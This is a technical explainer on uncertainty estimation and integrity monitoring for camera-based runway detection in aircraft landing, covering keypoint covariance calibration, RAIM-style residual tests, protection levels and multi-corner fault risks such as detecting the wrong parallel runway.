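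In July 2026, Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, published a method that adds uncertainty estimates to a trained YOLO-Pose model, a fast network that finds objects and their keypoints in one pass. They freeze all the model's weights and add output layers that compute a 2 × 2 covariance for each keypoint, centred on the position the frozen model predicts. Unlike the eight separate variances of the 2025 network, this covariance can describe an error that runs diagonally across the image. They use the Gaussian loss, and the paper prints both of its terms.

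The training errors also need reweighting. During training, such a model may assign several candidate predictions to each object, many of which it would discard in use, so Klushyn and colleagues give more weight to candidates with high confidence scores. They also divide the errors by the object's area, because calibration is otherwise worse for small objects, such as distant runways in a landing system. Without the two weights, the average gap between predicted and observed coverage rose from 5.8 to 6.9 percentage points for the smaller of their two YOLO-NAS-Pose models on COCO, the collection of everyday photographs.

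The last step is recalibration on images kept out of training. Each type of keypoint gets one factor, called a temperature, that multiplies all the sigmas for that type. This is a more careful version of the 20 per cent widening. An alternative fit uses a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, which needs a second number to set how heavy the tails are.

Klushyn and colleagues then tested whether discarding uncertain keypoints improves the results. They dropped keypoints whose variance was large relative to the object's size, which left 83 to 84 per cent. The table shows two measures for people in COCO photographs. Coverage error is the average gap, in percentage points, between predicted and observed coverage over all levels from 1 to 99 per cent. Sigma error is the average relative gap between the predicted sigma and the actual error size, over groups of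 keypoints with similar sigmas.

| Model and distribution | Coverage error, all keypoints | Coverage error after pruning | Sigma error, all keypoints | Sigma error after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Gaussian | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.7% | 4.7% |
| Small, Student-t | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| Large, Gaussian | 6.0 | 6.0 | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Large, Student-t | 0.2 | 0.4 | 7.7% | 5.6% |

Before recalibration, the large model had a coverage error of 2.5 points and a sigma error of 15.4 per cent. Gaussian recalibration nearly halved the sigma error but more than doubled the coverage error. This can happen because the best Gaussian variance, as derived above, is the mean squared error, and a few very large errors raise that mean a great deal. The fitted sigma is then too wide for the many ordinary keypoints and still far too narrow for the few bad ones.

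Pruning helped most with knees and ankles, where the detector often confuses the left leg with the right. But it can only remove mistakes that have a large sigma, so a badly wrong keypoint with a small sigma stays in. If the filter also discards correct but uncertain keypoints around it, the wrong keypoint has more influence on the pose.

A single temperature also can't correct a sigma that doesn't track image difficulty. The small version of YOLO26-Pose, a newer detector with a built-in uncertainty estimate, had a sigma error of 39 per cent. Recalibration lowered the error only to 35 per cent, while with the added layers it was 4 per cent.

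Klushyn and colleagues trained the small YOLO-NAS-Pose model on a private Airbus dataset of more than a million real images from approaches to several airports, by day and night. The Gaussian version was much better calibrated on this dataset than on COCO, and pruning improved its coverage further. They attribute this to a runway being a flat rectangle that the camera always sees from a similar direction, with little in front of it, whereas people bend, turn and stand behind one another. Runway corners also have no equivalent of the confusion between left and right legs, which produces some of the largest errors on COCO. The Gaussian assumption therefore seems reasonable for ordinary approaches.

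### From corner sigmas to a pose sigma

The sigma for the aircraft's position can be wrong even when the corner sigmas in the image are good. Klushyn and colleagues found the position covariance less well calibrated than the corner covariances it was computed from. They attribute this to the linear approximation, which becomes inaccurate when the runway is far away and covers few pixels, and to small errors in the camera's calibration, which the formula does not include. A 1 per cent error in the assumed focal length makes a computed distance of 2,000 m wrong by 20 m, more than the 15 m sigma that one pixel of edge noise produced in the earlier example. Better corner sigmas would not help, because the error is not in the corner positions.

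The 2024 comparison by Valentin and colleagues came before the network and assumed that a detector would supply the corner sigmas. Under the heavy-tailed noise that made the linear formula fail, the two slower methods stayed well calibrated, and Markov chain Monte Carlo gave the narrower predictions. But both methods were given the correct noise distribution. The 2025 network supplies only a Gaussian sigma, so in operation neither method would have any information about heavier tails.

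Correlation between corners is a similar gap. The 2024 study tested correlated errors because the researchers had sometimes seen them in real sensor data, but the network they built a year later outputs only a separate variance for each coordinate, without correlations. If four corners each have 1 pixel of noise and their errors are independent, their average position has a sigma of 0.5 pixels. With a correlation of 0.7 between every pair, that sigma is 0.88 pixels. A solver that assumes independence would then understate the uncertainty of a shift of the whole runway by almost half, even though each corner's sigma is correct.

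Errors also persist from one image to the next. Valentin and colleagues fed pose estimates from one real approach into a Kalman filter, using measurements at least one second apart to keep successive errors from being too similar. At that spacing, the correlation over time had fallen below a third of its maximum. The filter halved the stated uncertainty along each of the three axes, and each axis taken alone remained approximately calibrated, but the three together were calibrated only before filtering. A network that processes 30 images a second thus provides roughly one independent measurement a second. A filter that treats all 30 as independent would make its sigma up to 5.5 times too small.

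### What a 95 per cent score can hide

A calibration curve averages over a set of images. Suppose a network's sigma is exactly right in 999 images out of 1,000, but in the remaining one a coordinate is wrong by 20 sigma. A Gaussian distribution gives such an error a probability below $10^{-88}$.

If 10 of 10,000 images are bad and fall outside their 95 per cent intervals, and about 9,490 of the 9,990 good ones fall inside, the observed coverage is 94.9 per cent. Chance alone moves that figure by about 0.2 percentage points in a sample of this size. Detecting the 0.1-point shortfall at two standard errors would take more than 200,000 independent images. At the same rate of bad images, a set of 1,261 images, the size of the LARD validation set, has a 28 per cent chance of containing none.

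It is worth looking at the largest errors instead of the coverage, because that finds the bad images in the set. But if the network can't tell them from the good ones, it can only widen every sigma, which helps as little as it did with the misread runway edge. The loss is lowest when the sigmas are 18 per cent wider, and the bad coordinates are still wrong by 17 of the new sigmas. Methods that guarantee 95 per cent coverage still allow the same ten bad images, because their guarantee is also an average.

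The calibration curve also doesn't show how the bad images are distributed. They may be single frames scattered over many approaches, which a filter has some chance of rejecting. Or they may all come from one approach in 1,000, in which every frame is wrong because the runway has an unusual shoulder. If those errors exceed the alert limit and nothing else catches them, the integrity risk is 5,000 times the 2 in 10 million allowed for a Category I approach.

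### Fog at Charlotte

All of this assumes that the images in service resemble those used for training and calibration. When they do not, sigma no longer matches the actual error even on average, because the loss ties the two together only on the training images and the temperature is fitted to a similar set. The network still outputs a sigma for a very different image, but nothing in its training forced that sigma to be large.

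Klushyn and colleagues show a case of this at Charlotte Douglas International Airport. Their training data included dawn, dusk and night, but the fog on this approach differed from those conditions. The detector failed in several frames, and the predicted covariances did not consistently reflect the failure. They give only example frames from one airport, and don't report how often sigma stayed small or how large the position errors became. The frames do show that even a carefully calibrated network trained on a very large dataset can report low uncertainty when it is wrong.

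Widening every sigma in advance is impractical. Bringing a 20-sigma error within two sigmas would mean multiplying every sigma by ten, which would raise the distance sigma at 2,000 m from 15 m to 150 m even in perfect weather. Adding fog images to the training set is more promising for fog, but it does nothing for other conditions missing from the set.

Uncertainty can come from the image, such as when an obstacle hides a corner, or from gaps in what the network has learned, which is called epistemic uncertainty. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions may differ on an unfamiliar image, but networks trained on the same pictures may also make the same mistake. Klushyn and colleagues leave such estimates to future work and advise against treating the covariances as a complete safety signal.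 They recommend monitoring the input images or checking the integrity of the navigation output. Valentin and colleagues had warned in 2025 that their network could be severely wrong with high confidence on unfamiliar images, so they added a test of whether the four corners fit the known shape of the runway.

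## A runway end placed 184 metres too near

Valentin and colleagues show an image in which their network puts the far end of the runway 184 m closer than it is. They call this a common failure mode but don't say how common. They adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a satellite navigation test that checks redundant measurements against one another, to catch such errors in flight even when the reported sigmas are small.

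### Checking satellites against one another

A GPS receiver measures its range to each satellite and solves for four unknowns: three position coordinates and the error of its own clock. Four ranges are enough to do this, but like the two runway edges in the earlier example, they leave no extra measurement to check the result against. A fifth range should agree with the position computed from the other four. Stanford GPS Lab's *Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring (RAIM)* explains that a large disagreement may mean a satellite is faulty.

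Identifying the faulty satellite takes one more satellite than detecting that there is a fault. Similarly, if two tape measurements of the same wall disagree, there has been a mistake, but it takes a third measurement to tell which is wrong. According to the FAA (2009), detecting a fault requires five satellites, and detecting and excluding it requires six, or one fewer in each case if the aircraft adds its barometric altitude.

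*Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019), a paper on drone cameras, traces the first mathematically rigorous version of RAIM to Brown and colleagues. Walter and colleagues then developed weighted RAIM, which lets each satellite have its own noise level and so suits a network that outputs a different sigma for each corner. Both versions assume at most one faulty measurement, and Angus later revised them to allow for several.

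Measurements can pass the test even when one of them is faulty, because the faulty range may contribute too little to the test statistic to push it over the threshold (Navipedia, *RAIM Fundamentals*, 2011).

### The same test for four corners

Runway corners take the place of satellites, and the surveyed corner coordinates take the place of the satellites' known orbits. The solver fits the pose as usual. The software then divides each residual by the sigma that the network reported, squares the results and adds them up. The sum is the quantity that the solver minimised, taken at the best-fitting pose:

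$$T = \sum_k r_k^\top S_k^{-1} r_k.$$

If the network's errors are independent and Gaussian with the reported sigmas, $T$ follows a chi-square distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in the sum is its number of degrees of freedom. With $n$ keypoints and $m$ pose parameters it is $2n - m$, because the fit uses up $m$ of the $2n$ measurements. Four corners and a full pose leave two. The average of $T$ is then 2, and the probability that a good image exceeds a threshold $t$ is

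$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}.$$

A threshold of 5.99 rejects 5 per cent of good images, and a threshold of 23 rejects 1 in 100,000.

The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper differs from this description. It evaluates the chi-square density at $T$ and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold, which would reject the best fits and accept the worst. With two degrees of freedom, the density is exactly half the tail probability, so reversing the inequality would fix the test. With more degrees of freedom, the density is also low near zero, so the reversed test would also reject very good fits, and the software would need the tail probability itself. RunwayLib's *Integrity Check*, the documentation of Valentin's software, describes the test correctly. The test returns a tail probability, and a value below, say, 5 per cent counts as a failure.

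A smaller discrepancy is in the order of the steps. The printed algorithm removes the part of the error that a change of pose could explain, then divides by the sigmas. In general, this gives a true chi-square statistic only if all the sigmas are equal. Bruvik and colleagues avoid the problem in their follow-up paper by dividing first.

Two spare measurements are also too few to identify which corner is wrong. If the software leaves out any one corner, the other three supply six measurements for six unknowns, and a pose near the original will generally fit them exactly. The fit therefore looks equally good whichever corner is left out, so the software can reject the whole image but cannot correct the pose by removing the bad corner.

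### Testing the test

Valentin and colleagues first computed $T$ for the ResNet18 version's ordinary predictions on the LARD validation images. The values closely followed the theoretical chi-square curve.

That agreement does not quite settle whether the sigmas are right. The calibration curve suggested widening them by about 20 per cent. Without that correction, the sigmas would by themselves raise the average of $T$ from 2 to about 2.9. Errors shared between corners lower the average, because the pose absorbs part of them, so the two effects may have partly cancelled.

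To simulate the fault, the researchers kept the same predictions but moved the surveyed position of the runway's far end 184 m further away. In every image, the detected runway end was then 184 m short of where the software expected it. The new values of $T$ were clearly separated from the ordinary ones, and the researchers concluded that they could reliably detect this kind of error. They show the separation in a plot but give no rate of missed faults.

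The experiment used a synthetic fault of one kind and one size, and the sigmas came from correct detections. When a network mistakes a taxiway crossing or a change of tarmac for the runway end, it may output quite different sigmas and misplace the two corners by different amounts. The experiment shows that the test responds to one pattern of inconsistency, but not how many of the network's own mistakes the test would catch.

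The fault also involves two corners, and four-corner RAIM cannot detect every two-corner fault. Bruvik and colleagues require the unaffected keypoints to be enough to determine a pose alone, but two corners give only four measurements for six unknowns. Some two-corner errors leave a residual and others leave none, so detecting this one does not mean that RAIM would detect the others.

### How large is 184 metres in the image?

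An error of 184 m at the far end of the runway is small in the image, because a pixel covers a lot of ground at that distance. The camera in the earlier example is at a height of 105 m, 2,000 m from the near end of a runway 3,000 m long and 50 m wide. Moving the far end 184 m closer lowers it by 5.9 pixels in the image and widens it by 2.8 pixels, from 73.5 to 76.3.

If the orientation is unknown, the solver can account for the 5.9 pixels almost perfectly by changing the aircraft's height and pitch. The error then shows only in the width of the far end, because the width of the near end determines the distance, which determines how wide the far end should look. With 1 pixel of noise in every coordinate, an excess of 2.8 pixels in that width is about two standard deviations.

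If an inertial sensor supplies the orientation, the solver can no longer use pitch to explain the vertical shift, and the same fault stands out:

| | Orientation unknown | Orientation supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | 2 | 5 |
| Average $T$ without the fault | 2 | 5 |
| Average $T$ with the fault | 5.8 | 43.7 |
| Faults detected, if the test rejects 5% of good images | 40% | over 99.9% |
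| Faults detected, if it rejects 1 in 100,000 | 0.4% | 84% |

The last row matters for an aircraft because, at about one independent image a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 20 seconds or so. Bruvik and colleagues use a rate of 1 in 100,000 in their simulations. At that rate, the test with two degrees of freedom misses nearly every fault of this kind, and they describe its detection power as severely limited.

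These figures make the clean separation in the experiment somewhat puzzling. Its crops were 224 pixels wide and its typical sigma was about 1 pixel. For a 3,000 m runway in such a crop, the same geometry gives an average $T$ of about 8 at most with the fault, so the faulty values would overlap heavily with the ordinary ones. Shorter runways would increase the separation, and so would smaller sigmas, since halving every sigma quadruples what the fault adds to $T$. The plot pools runways and distances, so it does not show which of these, if either, explains the result.

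The runway end is off by 184 m, but the aircraft's estimated position is off by much less. When the orientation is unknown, the best fit in this example puts the aircraft 5 m too close and 3 m too low. The distance error is well within its sigma of 15 m, but the height error is about two and a half times its sigma of 1.2 m. When the orientation is supplied, the estimated distance is 56 m too long, though the test usually rejects the image in that case.

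### When the sigmas are wrong

The test divides by the sigmas that the network reports, so it inherits their errors. Suppose every reported sigma is $c$ times the true one. $T$ then shrinks by a factor of $c^2$. With two degrees of freedom, a threshold meant to reject a share $\alpha$ of good images actually rejects

$$\alpha^{c^2}.$$

The table uses a threshold of 5.99, so $\alpha$ is 5 per cent. If the sigmas were right, the fault in the last column would add 16 to $T$ on average, about four times as much as the misplaced runway end adds in the example with unknown orientation.

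| Reported sigma | Good images rejected | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 47% | 0.1% |
| 20% too small | 15% | 1.3% |
| Correct | 5% | 4.3% |
| 20% too large | 1.3% | 11% |
| Twice the true value | 0.0006% | 78% |

Sigmas that are too small therefore cause false alarms, and sigmas that are too large hide faults. Valentin and colleagues describe both effects correctly, but they reverse them when they add that slight underconfidence is generally safer because it "maintains higher sensitivity to measurement failures" while causing more false alarms. Slight overconfidence has those effects. An underconfident network reports sigmas that are too large, which lowers both the sensitivity and the number of false alarms.

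Underconfidence may still be useful, because a wrong pose that passes the test does less harm in a Kalman filter if its sigma is large. A designer who widens the sigmas for this reason could keep the test's sensitivity by lowering its threshold to match.

A constant factor has the same effect as moving the threshold, so the designer can correct for it fairly easily by counting false alarms on recorded approaches and adjusting the threshold. A factor that changes with the weather or differs between corners is harder to correct. If haze leads the network to report a sigma of 3 pixels for the far corners and 1 pixel for the near ones, the misplaced runway end adds only 0.4 to $T$ instead of 3.9. The test can then barely detect mistakes at the far end, where the corners are smallest and the network is most likely to confuse them with something else.

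The opposite pattern, with small sigmas on the wrong corners and large sigmas on the correct ones, is worse for the pose because the solver fits the wrong corners more closely. The disagreement is then mainly at the correct corners, where the large sigmas reduce its contribution to $T$.

### Why random sampling is not a substitute

Computer vision has had its own remedy for bad points for much longer. Fischler and Bolles (1981) introduced random sample consensus (RANSAC) for data with a substantial share of gross errors. One of their main applications was locating a camera from landmarks with known positions, the problem treated here.

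RANSAC picks a few points at random, just enough to compute a pose, and counts how many of the other points agree with that pose to within a chosen tolerance. It repeats this many times and keeps the pose with the most agreeing points. The method is meant to exclude bad points, which would affect the whole solution in least squares.

RANSAC is of little use with only four corners, because a full pose needs at least three. If one corner is wrong, the three good ones are consistent with each other, but so is every set of three that includes the bad one, for the same reason that RAIM could not identify the bad corner. If the whole far end is wrong, as in the 184 m case, only two corners are correct, so every sample of three contains at least one bad corner. RANSAC is more useful with dozens of points, for instance along the runway edges.

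Even then, the probability attached to RANSAC differs from integrity risk. Suppose 60 per cent of the points are good. A random sample of three is entirely good with probability 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so 19 samples give a 99 per cent chance of at least one clean sample. That figure does not include the chance that a pose from wrong points fits more of the points than the pose from the clean sample, or measure how far off the chosen pose would then be. Bruvik and colleagues point out more generally that RANSAC and similar methods make a pose more robust to mismatched points, but do not divide a permitted risk among possible faults or limit the effect of undetected ones.

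RAIM can exclude measurements too. In the procedure Navipedia describes, the receiver drops the measurement most likely to be at fault and may repeat the test until it passes. But RAIM starts from stated noise levels and permitted rates of false alarms and missed faults, while RANSAC starts from a tolerance in pixels.

A designer who runs RANSAC before the chi-square test to get the benefits of both can't use the test's usual threshold. RANSAC keeps the points that fit best, so their residuals are smaller than those of an unselected set. This makes $T$ too low, and the test passes images more often than its stated error rates imply. The designer has to work out the distribution of $T$ after the selection, or measure it on images with known faults.

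## Bounding errors that the consistency check cannot see

An image can pass the residual test with one of its corners in the wrong place, and the test doesn't show how large the resulting pose error could be. In August 2026, Bruvik and colleagues extended the test, which Valentin and colleagues had tried on the misplaced runway end, to bound this error. For each component of the pose, they compute a protection level, an error bound meant to hold with a stated probability even if the test has missed a fault. If the landing system finds that this bound is smaller than the alert limit, the crew may use the pose. Otherwise, the system declares itself unavailable and the crew turn to other instruments.

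It is hard to bound a fault of unknown size and direction that has already passed the consistency check. A multiple of sigma would not work as the bound, because sigma describes only nominal error.

### The part of a fault that the pose absorbs

Least squares splits any fault $f$ into two parts:

$$f = H H^{\dagger} f + (I - H H^{\dagger}) f.$$

The first part lies in the column space of $H$, the set of pixel shifts that small changes of pose can produce. The solver fits this part as a change of pose, which moves the estimate by $H^{\dagger} f$. The second part stays in the residual. Uwineza and Farrell showed for satellite navigation, in *RAIM and Failure Mode Slope* (2023), that this part does not affect the estimate.

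In the earlier example, the runway is 50 m wide and 3,000 m long, and the camera is 1,000 m from the near end and 150 m up. If the detector marks both near corners 20 pixels too low, the solver raises the estimated height by 3.6 m and adjusts the pitch slightly. The height error is then about five times its sigma of 0.7 m, but to a linear approximation the residual of the four-corner fit does not change.

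A fault that the consistency check cannot see could be any size, so no finite bound exists unless the designer restricts which measurements can be wrong. Bruvik and colleagues restrict them with a list of fault hypotheses. In each hypothesis, a set of keypoints may be off by any amount in any direction, while the rest follow the noise model. The remaining keypoints must determine the pose on their own, so the list for four corners can contain only the four hypotheses in which a single corner is wrong.

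For each hypothesis the software then looks for the fault that moves the pose furthest while leaving the least in the residual. The ratio of the two is the slope:

$$g = \frac{|(H^{\dagger} f)_j|}{\lVert (I - H H^{\dagger}) f \rVert},$$

where $j$ is the pose component of interest. Doubling a fault doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the slope depends on the fault's direction and not on its size. The worst direction has an exact formula, and the software does not have to search for it.

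Uwineza and Farrell work out slopes for a receiver with six satellites and four unknowns, which leaves two spare measurements. With one faulty range, the largest slope is 2.1 m of horizontal error per metre of residual. With two it is 6.8 m, and with three there is always some combination of errors that leaves no residual. The worst pair includes the satellite with the lowest single-fault slope, so a designer cannot find the dangerous combinations by ranking single faults. They also give a five-measurement example in which a fault in any one of three measurements is undetectable, because the spare measurement provides no check on those three.

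### From a risk budget to a bound

The bound depends on the size of the worst fault as well as its direction, and the size comes from the permitted risks. In their example, Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, independently of the others. They allow an integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 and the same probability of a false alarm.

Under these assumptions, all four corners are good with probability 0.9996. Exactly one is wrong with probability 4 in 10,000, and two or more are wrong with probability 6 in 100 million. The algorithm does not monitor for two or more wrong corners, so it subtracts the probability of that case from the integrity budget. It splits the remainder equally between nominal error and single faults, 4.97 in a million each.

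With a false-alarm budget of 1 in 100,000, the threshold for the test statistic is 23, as before. The length of the residual, in units of the noise, is the square root of the statistic, so its threshold $\tau$ is 4.8.

The test may miss a fault only as often as the budget permits:

$$P_{\text{MD}} = \frac{4.97 \times 10^{-6}}{4 \times 10^{-4}} \approx 0.0124,$$

or about one fault in 80. How much residual does a fault have to leave before the test misses it only that often? Noise may shorten the measured residual, so the answer is more than 4.8. A standard Gaussian variable falls 2.2 or more below its mean about once in 80 times, which suggests 4.8 + 2.2 = 7.0. The exact calculation uses the non-central chi-square distribution and also gives a value $\bar{\lambda}$ of about 7.0.

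A fault that leaves 7 units in the residual moves the pose by at most 7 times the slope. Nominal error comes on top of that. Its half of the budget corresponds to a multiplier $k$ of about 4.6 sigmas, and the protection level is the sum:

$$\text{PL}_j = \bar{\lambda}\, g_{\max} + k\, \sigma_j,$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest slope among the hypotheses.

The sum covers faults of every size. If a fault moves the pose by more than the first term, the test misses it less than once in 80 times. A smaller fault may pass the test nearly always, but noise would then have to exceed 4.6 sigmas to push the error past the bound.

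### Why four corners give a bound of over 400 metres

Bruvik and colleagues found an along-track error bound of over 400 m with four corners, a pixel noise of 1 and the camera 1 km from the runway. At 2 km on a 3° glide path, the bound was over 700 m, but it fell below 140 m if another sensor supplied the orientation.

They attribute the large figures to the difficulty of judging depth from a nearly head-on view. Putting the same geometry into the linear formulas shows how much each term contributes:

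| Geometry | Along-track sigma | Worst slope | Fault term | Nominal term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km, orientation unknown | 3.8 m | 61 m | 425 m | 17 m | 442 m |
| 2 km, orientation unknown | 15 m | 95 m | 660 m | 69 m | 730 m |
| 2 km, orientation supplied | 11 m | 12 m | 87 m | 51 m | 138 m |

At 1 km, the camera's distance estimate is quite accurate, with a sigma of under 4 m. Nearly all of the bound comes from how weak a check the corners provide on one another. An error at the near end can be detected only from the width of the far end in the image. The far end is four times as far away, so that width changes 16 times less per metre of distance.

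A near corner therefore has to be about 160 pixels (21 m on the ground) out of place sideways before the test catches the error 79 times in 80. A corner 20 pixels too far out shortens the estimated distance by 52 m, almost 14 standard deviations, but raises the average test statistic only from 2 to 2.7, far below the threshold of 23.

Adding keypoints along the runway edges tightens the bound quickly because each one can be checked against its neighbours. At 1 km, the along-track bound falls from over 400 m with four keypoints to roughly 32 m with 20, and below 26 m with 30. In theory, the nominal term shrinks with the square root of the number of keypoints, and the fault term shrinks faster, with the three-quarter power of that number. Bruvik and colleagues conclude that the two terms are comparable for small and moderate numbers of keypoints. That may be true for about five or more, but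 with four corners at 1 km the fault term is about 25 times the nominal one.

With five or more keypoints, the system can also monitor faults in two keypoints at once. This makes the bound larger, because two wrong keypoints can be consistent with each other, but the relative increase shrinks as the number of keypoints grows.

### What the bound costs in availability

Under the Category I horizontal alert limit of 40 m, a system with a bound of 442 m would be unavailable even on an approach where its distance error was 4 m, because that approach cannot be distinguished from one with a misplaced near corner. With 20 keypoints and a bound of 32 m, the same system could be used.

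At 2 km with orientation unknown, the cross-track and elevation bounds were between 24 and 52 m. The elevation bound was the larger and would exceed even the loosest Category I vertical limit, 35 m. With orientation supplied, the cross-track bound was about 2.5 m and the elevation bound about 6 m, which is within the strictest vertical limit of 10 m. The remaining obstacle is the along-track bound of nearly 140 m. The standard horizontal limit is the same in every direction, but a separate, looser limit for along-track distance might be defensible, since 138 m of distance on a 3° path corresponds to only about 7 m of height.

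Supplying the orientation therefore improves availability more than any plausible reduction in pixel noise. Both terms of the bound are proportional to pixel noise, so halving the noise only halves the bound. The camera could hardly supply the orientation, because with four corners the roll and yaw bounds were above 4°, although the pitch bound was under half a degree. The comparison treats the supplied orientation as exact, but a real inertial sensor has some error, which a complete bound would have to include.

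The example's budgets are also looser than those for a real approach. Its false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000 per image, or 15 in 100,000 over 15 seconds at one independent image a second. *ARAIM TSG Reference ADD v3.1*, a technical description of an advanced form of RAIM, gives the international continuity requirement as 8 in a million per 15 seconds, nearly 20 times stricter. Meeting it would raise the threshold $\tau$ from 4.8 to about 5.4 and the bound at 1 km from 442 m to about 478 m.

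A backup system doesn't need to be available as often as a primary one. Thys and colleagues count a protection level above the alert limit as a loss of continuity, and they assume that weather makes the camera unusable in one approach out of 20. Their design tolerates this because the camera and satellite navigation rarely fail in the same approach. Fog over an airport with jammed satellite signals would still leave the aircraft without either.

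### A fault rate that nobody has measured

The 1 in 10,000 probability that a given corner is faulty in an image is an assumption. Bruvik and colleagues acknowledge that keypoint networks, unlike satellite navigation, have no fault model calibrated on historical monitoring, and they leave measuring the fault rate to future work. Thys and colleagues' rate of 1.6 in 10,000 is no better supported, and it is per approach rather than per image. With four corners, the assumed probability gives 4 faults per 10,000 images, and an approach contains many images.

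The table shows how much the bound depends on this number. It gives the along-track bound at 1 km with four corners, both for the integrity budget in the example and for the budget of 2 in 10 million that Category I allows for a whole approach. For simplicity, it applies each budget to a single image.

| Assumed fault rate per corner | Budget of 1 in 100,000 | Budget of 2 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
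| 1 in 100,000 | 375 m | 480 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 442 m | 527 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 507 m | no finite bound |
| 2 in 1,000 | no finite bound | no finite bound |

A tenfold error in the assumed fault rate changes the bound by less than a fifth, provided a bound still exists. There is no bound once the probability of two or more simultaneous faults, which the four-corner system cannot monitor, reaches the total budget. This happens at about 1.3 faults per 1,000 corners for the looser budget and at 1.8 per 10,000 for the Category I budget, which is less than twice the assumed rate.

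The size of the bound is therefore fairly robust, but whether a bound exists at all depends on how often several corners are wrong together. This is rare in the example mainly because corner errors are assumed to be independent, which gives any particular pair a probability of 1 in 100 million of being wrong together. If one in 40 faulty corners came with a second, the unmonitored probability would reach 1 in 100,000 and use up the example's entire budget.

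The misplaced runway end is a fault of this kind, since a single cause makes two corners wrong. The four-corner protection level does not cover it, although the residual test will sometimes detect it.

Using 20 keypoints does not remove the problem. If the network mistakes the border of a paved shoulder for the runway edge along one whole side, that one mistake makes ten keypoints wrong. The residual may well reveal the fault, because a wider runway doesn't look quite like a nearer one, but a bound computed for one or two faulty keypoints doesn't cover this case.

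Wrong sigmas also affect the bound. If the network reports 1 pixel of noise but the true noise is 2 pixels, the software still computes a bound of 442 m at 1 km. The correct bound would be nearly 600 m, because with the extra noise the test misses larger faults at the same rate of once in 80. The mismatch would probably show up in service as frequent false alarms, on about 1 good image in 18.

### When the linear approximation fails

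The derivation assumes that the estimated pose is close enough to the true one for straight-line approximations to hold. An error of 442 m at a range of 1,000 m is too large for that assumption. The software also evaluates $H$ at the estimated pose, which is the wrong pose if there is a fault.

Suppose the detector marks one near corner 28 m outside its true position. The near end looks much too wide, and the solver places the aircraft about 360 m too close to the runway. From this false position the far end also seems closer and appears to provide a better check than it does, so the computed bound shrinks from 442 m to about 360 m. The error is then as large as the bound, and the test misses this fault about 4 per cent of the time, roughly three times the permitted rate. If the detector marks the corner inside its true position instead, the aircraft seems further away and the bound grows,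 which gives some extra margin.

With 20 keypoints, the undetected errors are much smaller and the linear approximation should be better. Bruvik and colleagues state that the bound holds only up to the linearisation. They report the size of the bounds in different simulated geometries but not how often errors exceeded them, so the stated probability has not yet been tested, even in simulation. They plan to validate the method on real images from LARD, the runway dataset used for the corner network.

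### The wrong runway

A common-mode error shifts several measurements together so that they still agree with one another. In a constructed example, an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, 400 m apart, whose near ends line up. The aircraft is approaching the left runway, but the detector marks the four corners of the right runway, each to within a pixel. The software pairs these corners with the surveyed corners of the left runway.

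The true pose shifted 400 m to the left fits these measurements perfectly, because from there the left runway would look exactly as the right one does now. The residual therefore contains only ordinary noise, and sigma and the protection level are the same as on a correct approach. At 2 km with orientation supplied, the cross-track bound is about 2.5 m, but the true error is 400 m, 160 times as large.

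None of the improvements discussed so far helps when the network detects the wrong parallel runway. Extra keypoints would also lie on the wrong runway. Knowing the orientation doesn't help because the runways are parallel, so the false pose differs from the true one only in position. A better-calibrated network would output the same small sigmas, which would be correct for the corners it found.

If each corner had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the probability of all four being wrong would be $(10^{-4})^4$, or 1 in $10^{16}$. But a network that chooses the wrong runway gets all four corners wrong at once. If that happened once in 10,000 approaches and nothing else caught it, the integrity risk would be 500 times the Category I limit. This mistake is plausible, since Thys and colleagues include landmarks from the wrong runway among their main scene failures, but nobody has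 published a rate for it.

In satellite navigation, the equivalent problem is called a constellation fault. *Determination of fault probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a fault whose root cause can affect several satellites at once, and distinguishes it from a satellite fault, whose root cause can affect only one. Advanced RAIM (ARAIM), which works with several satellite systems and more than one simultaneous fault, gives each type its own probability, so the calculation does not have to treat a shared failure as independent failures that happened to coincide.

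A camera system could similarly have a separate hypothesis for "wrong runway". But the residual test could not detect this error, because every keypoint would be wrong, so the error's whole probability would count against the integrity budget. The designer would have to show that the error is rarer than the budget allows, or check the pose against a measurement from outside the image. A rough position is enough to expose a 400 m shift. Thys and colleagues suggest using an external position estimate to limit where in the image the system searches for the runway, which would prevent many such mistakes. The external position must not depend on earlier camera fixes of the wrong runway.

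An error in the camera's assumed focal length is a milder case. At 1 km, a 1 per cent error changes the estimated distance by more than two and a half standard deviations but adds only about 0.2 to the test statistic. An engineer can measure this error before the flight, unlike a wrong choice of runway, and allow for the remainder in the noise model. Bruvik and colleagues' method can handle correlated noise if the correlation is known.

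### Where fault rates could come from

Faults have to be defined before they can be counted, and Walter, Blanch and colleagues (2019) stress in *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* that the definition must be precise for all observers to agree on whether a fault has occurred. For a keypoint, the bound suggests a definition, since any error that the Gaussian model does not cover, such as one of six sigmas, has to count as a fault.

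This definition makes the fault rate sensitive to heavy tails. For example, if errors followed a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, about one coordinate in 240 would be off by more than five times the distribution's scale. Since each corner has two coordinates, the fault rate per corner would be about 80 times the assumed rate. A designer could use a wider Gaussian to cover the tail, but this would also increase the bound. Klushyn and colleagues' good Gaussian fit on runways suggests that the true rate may be far lower, but average calibration does not show how often errors exceed five sigmas.

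Existing image sets are too small to confirm the assumed gross error rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner. Even if the corner network had made no gross error on any of the 1,261 LARD validation images, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 1 image in 420 contains one. If gross errors affected one corner at a time, the limit would be 6 in 10,000 per corner. Establishing a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent examples without a gross error.

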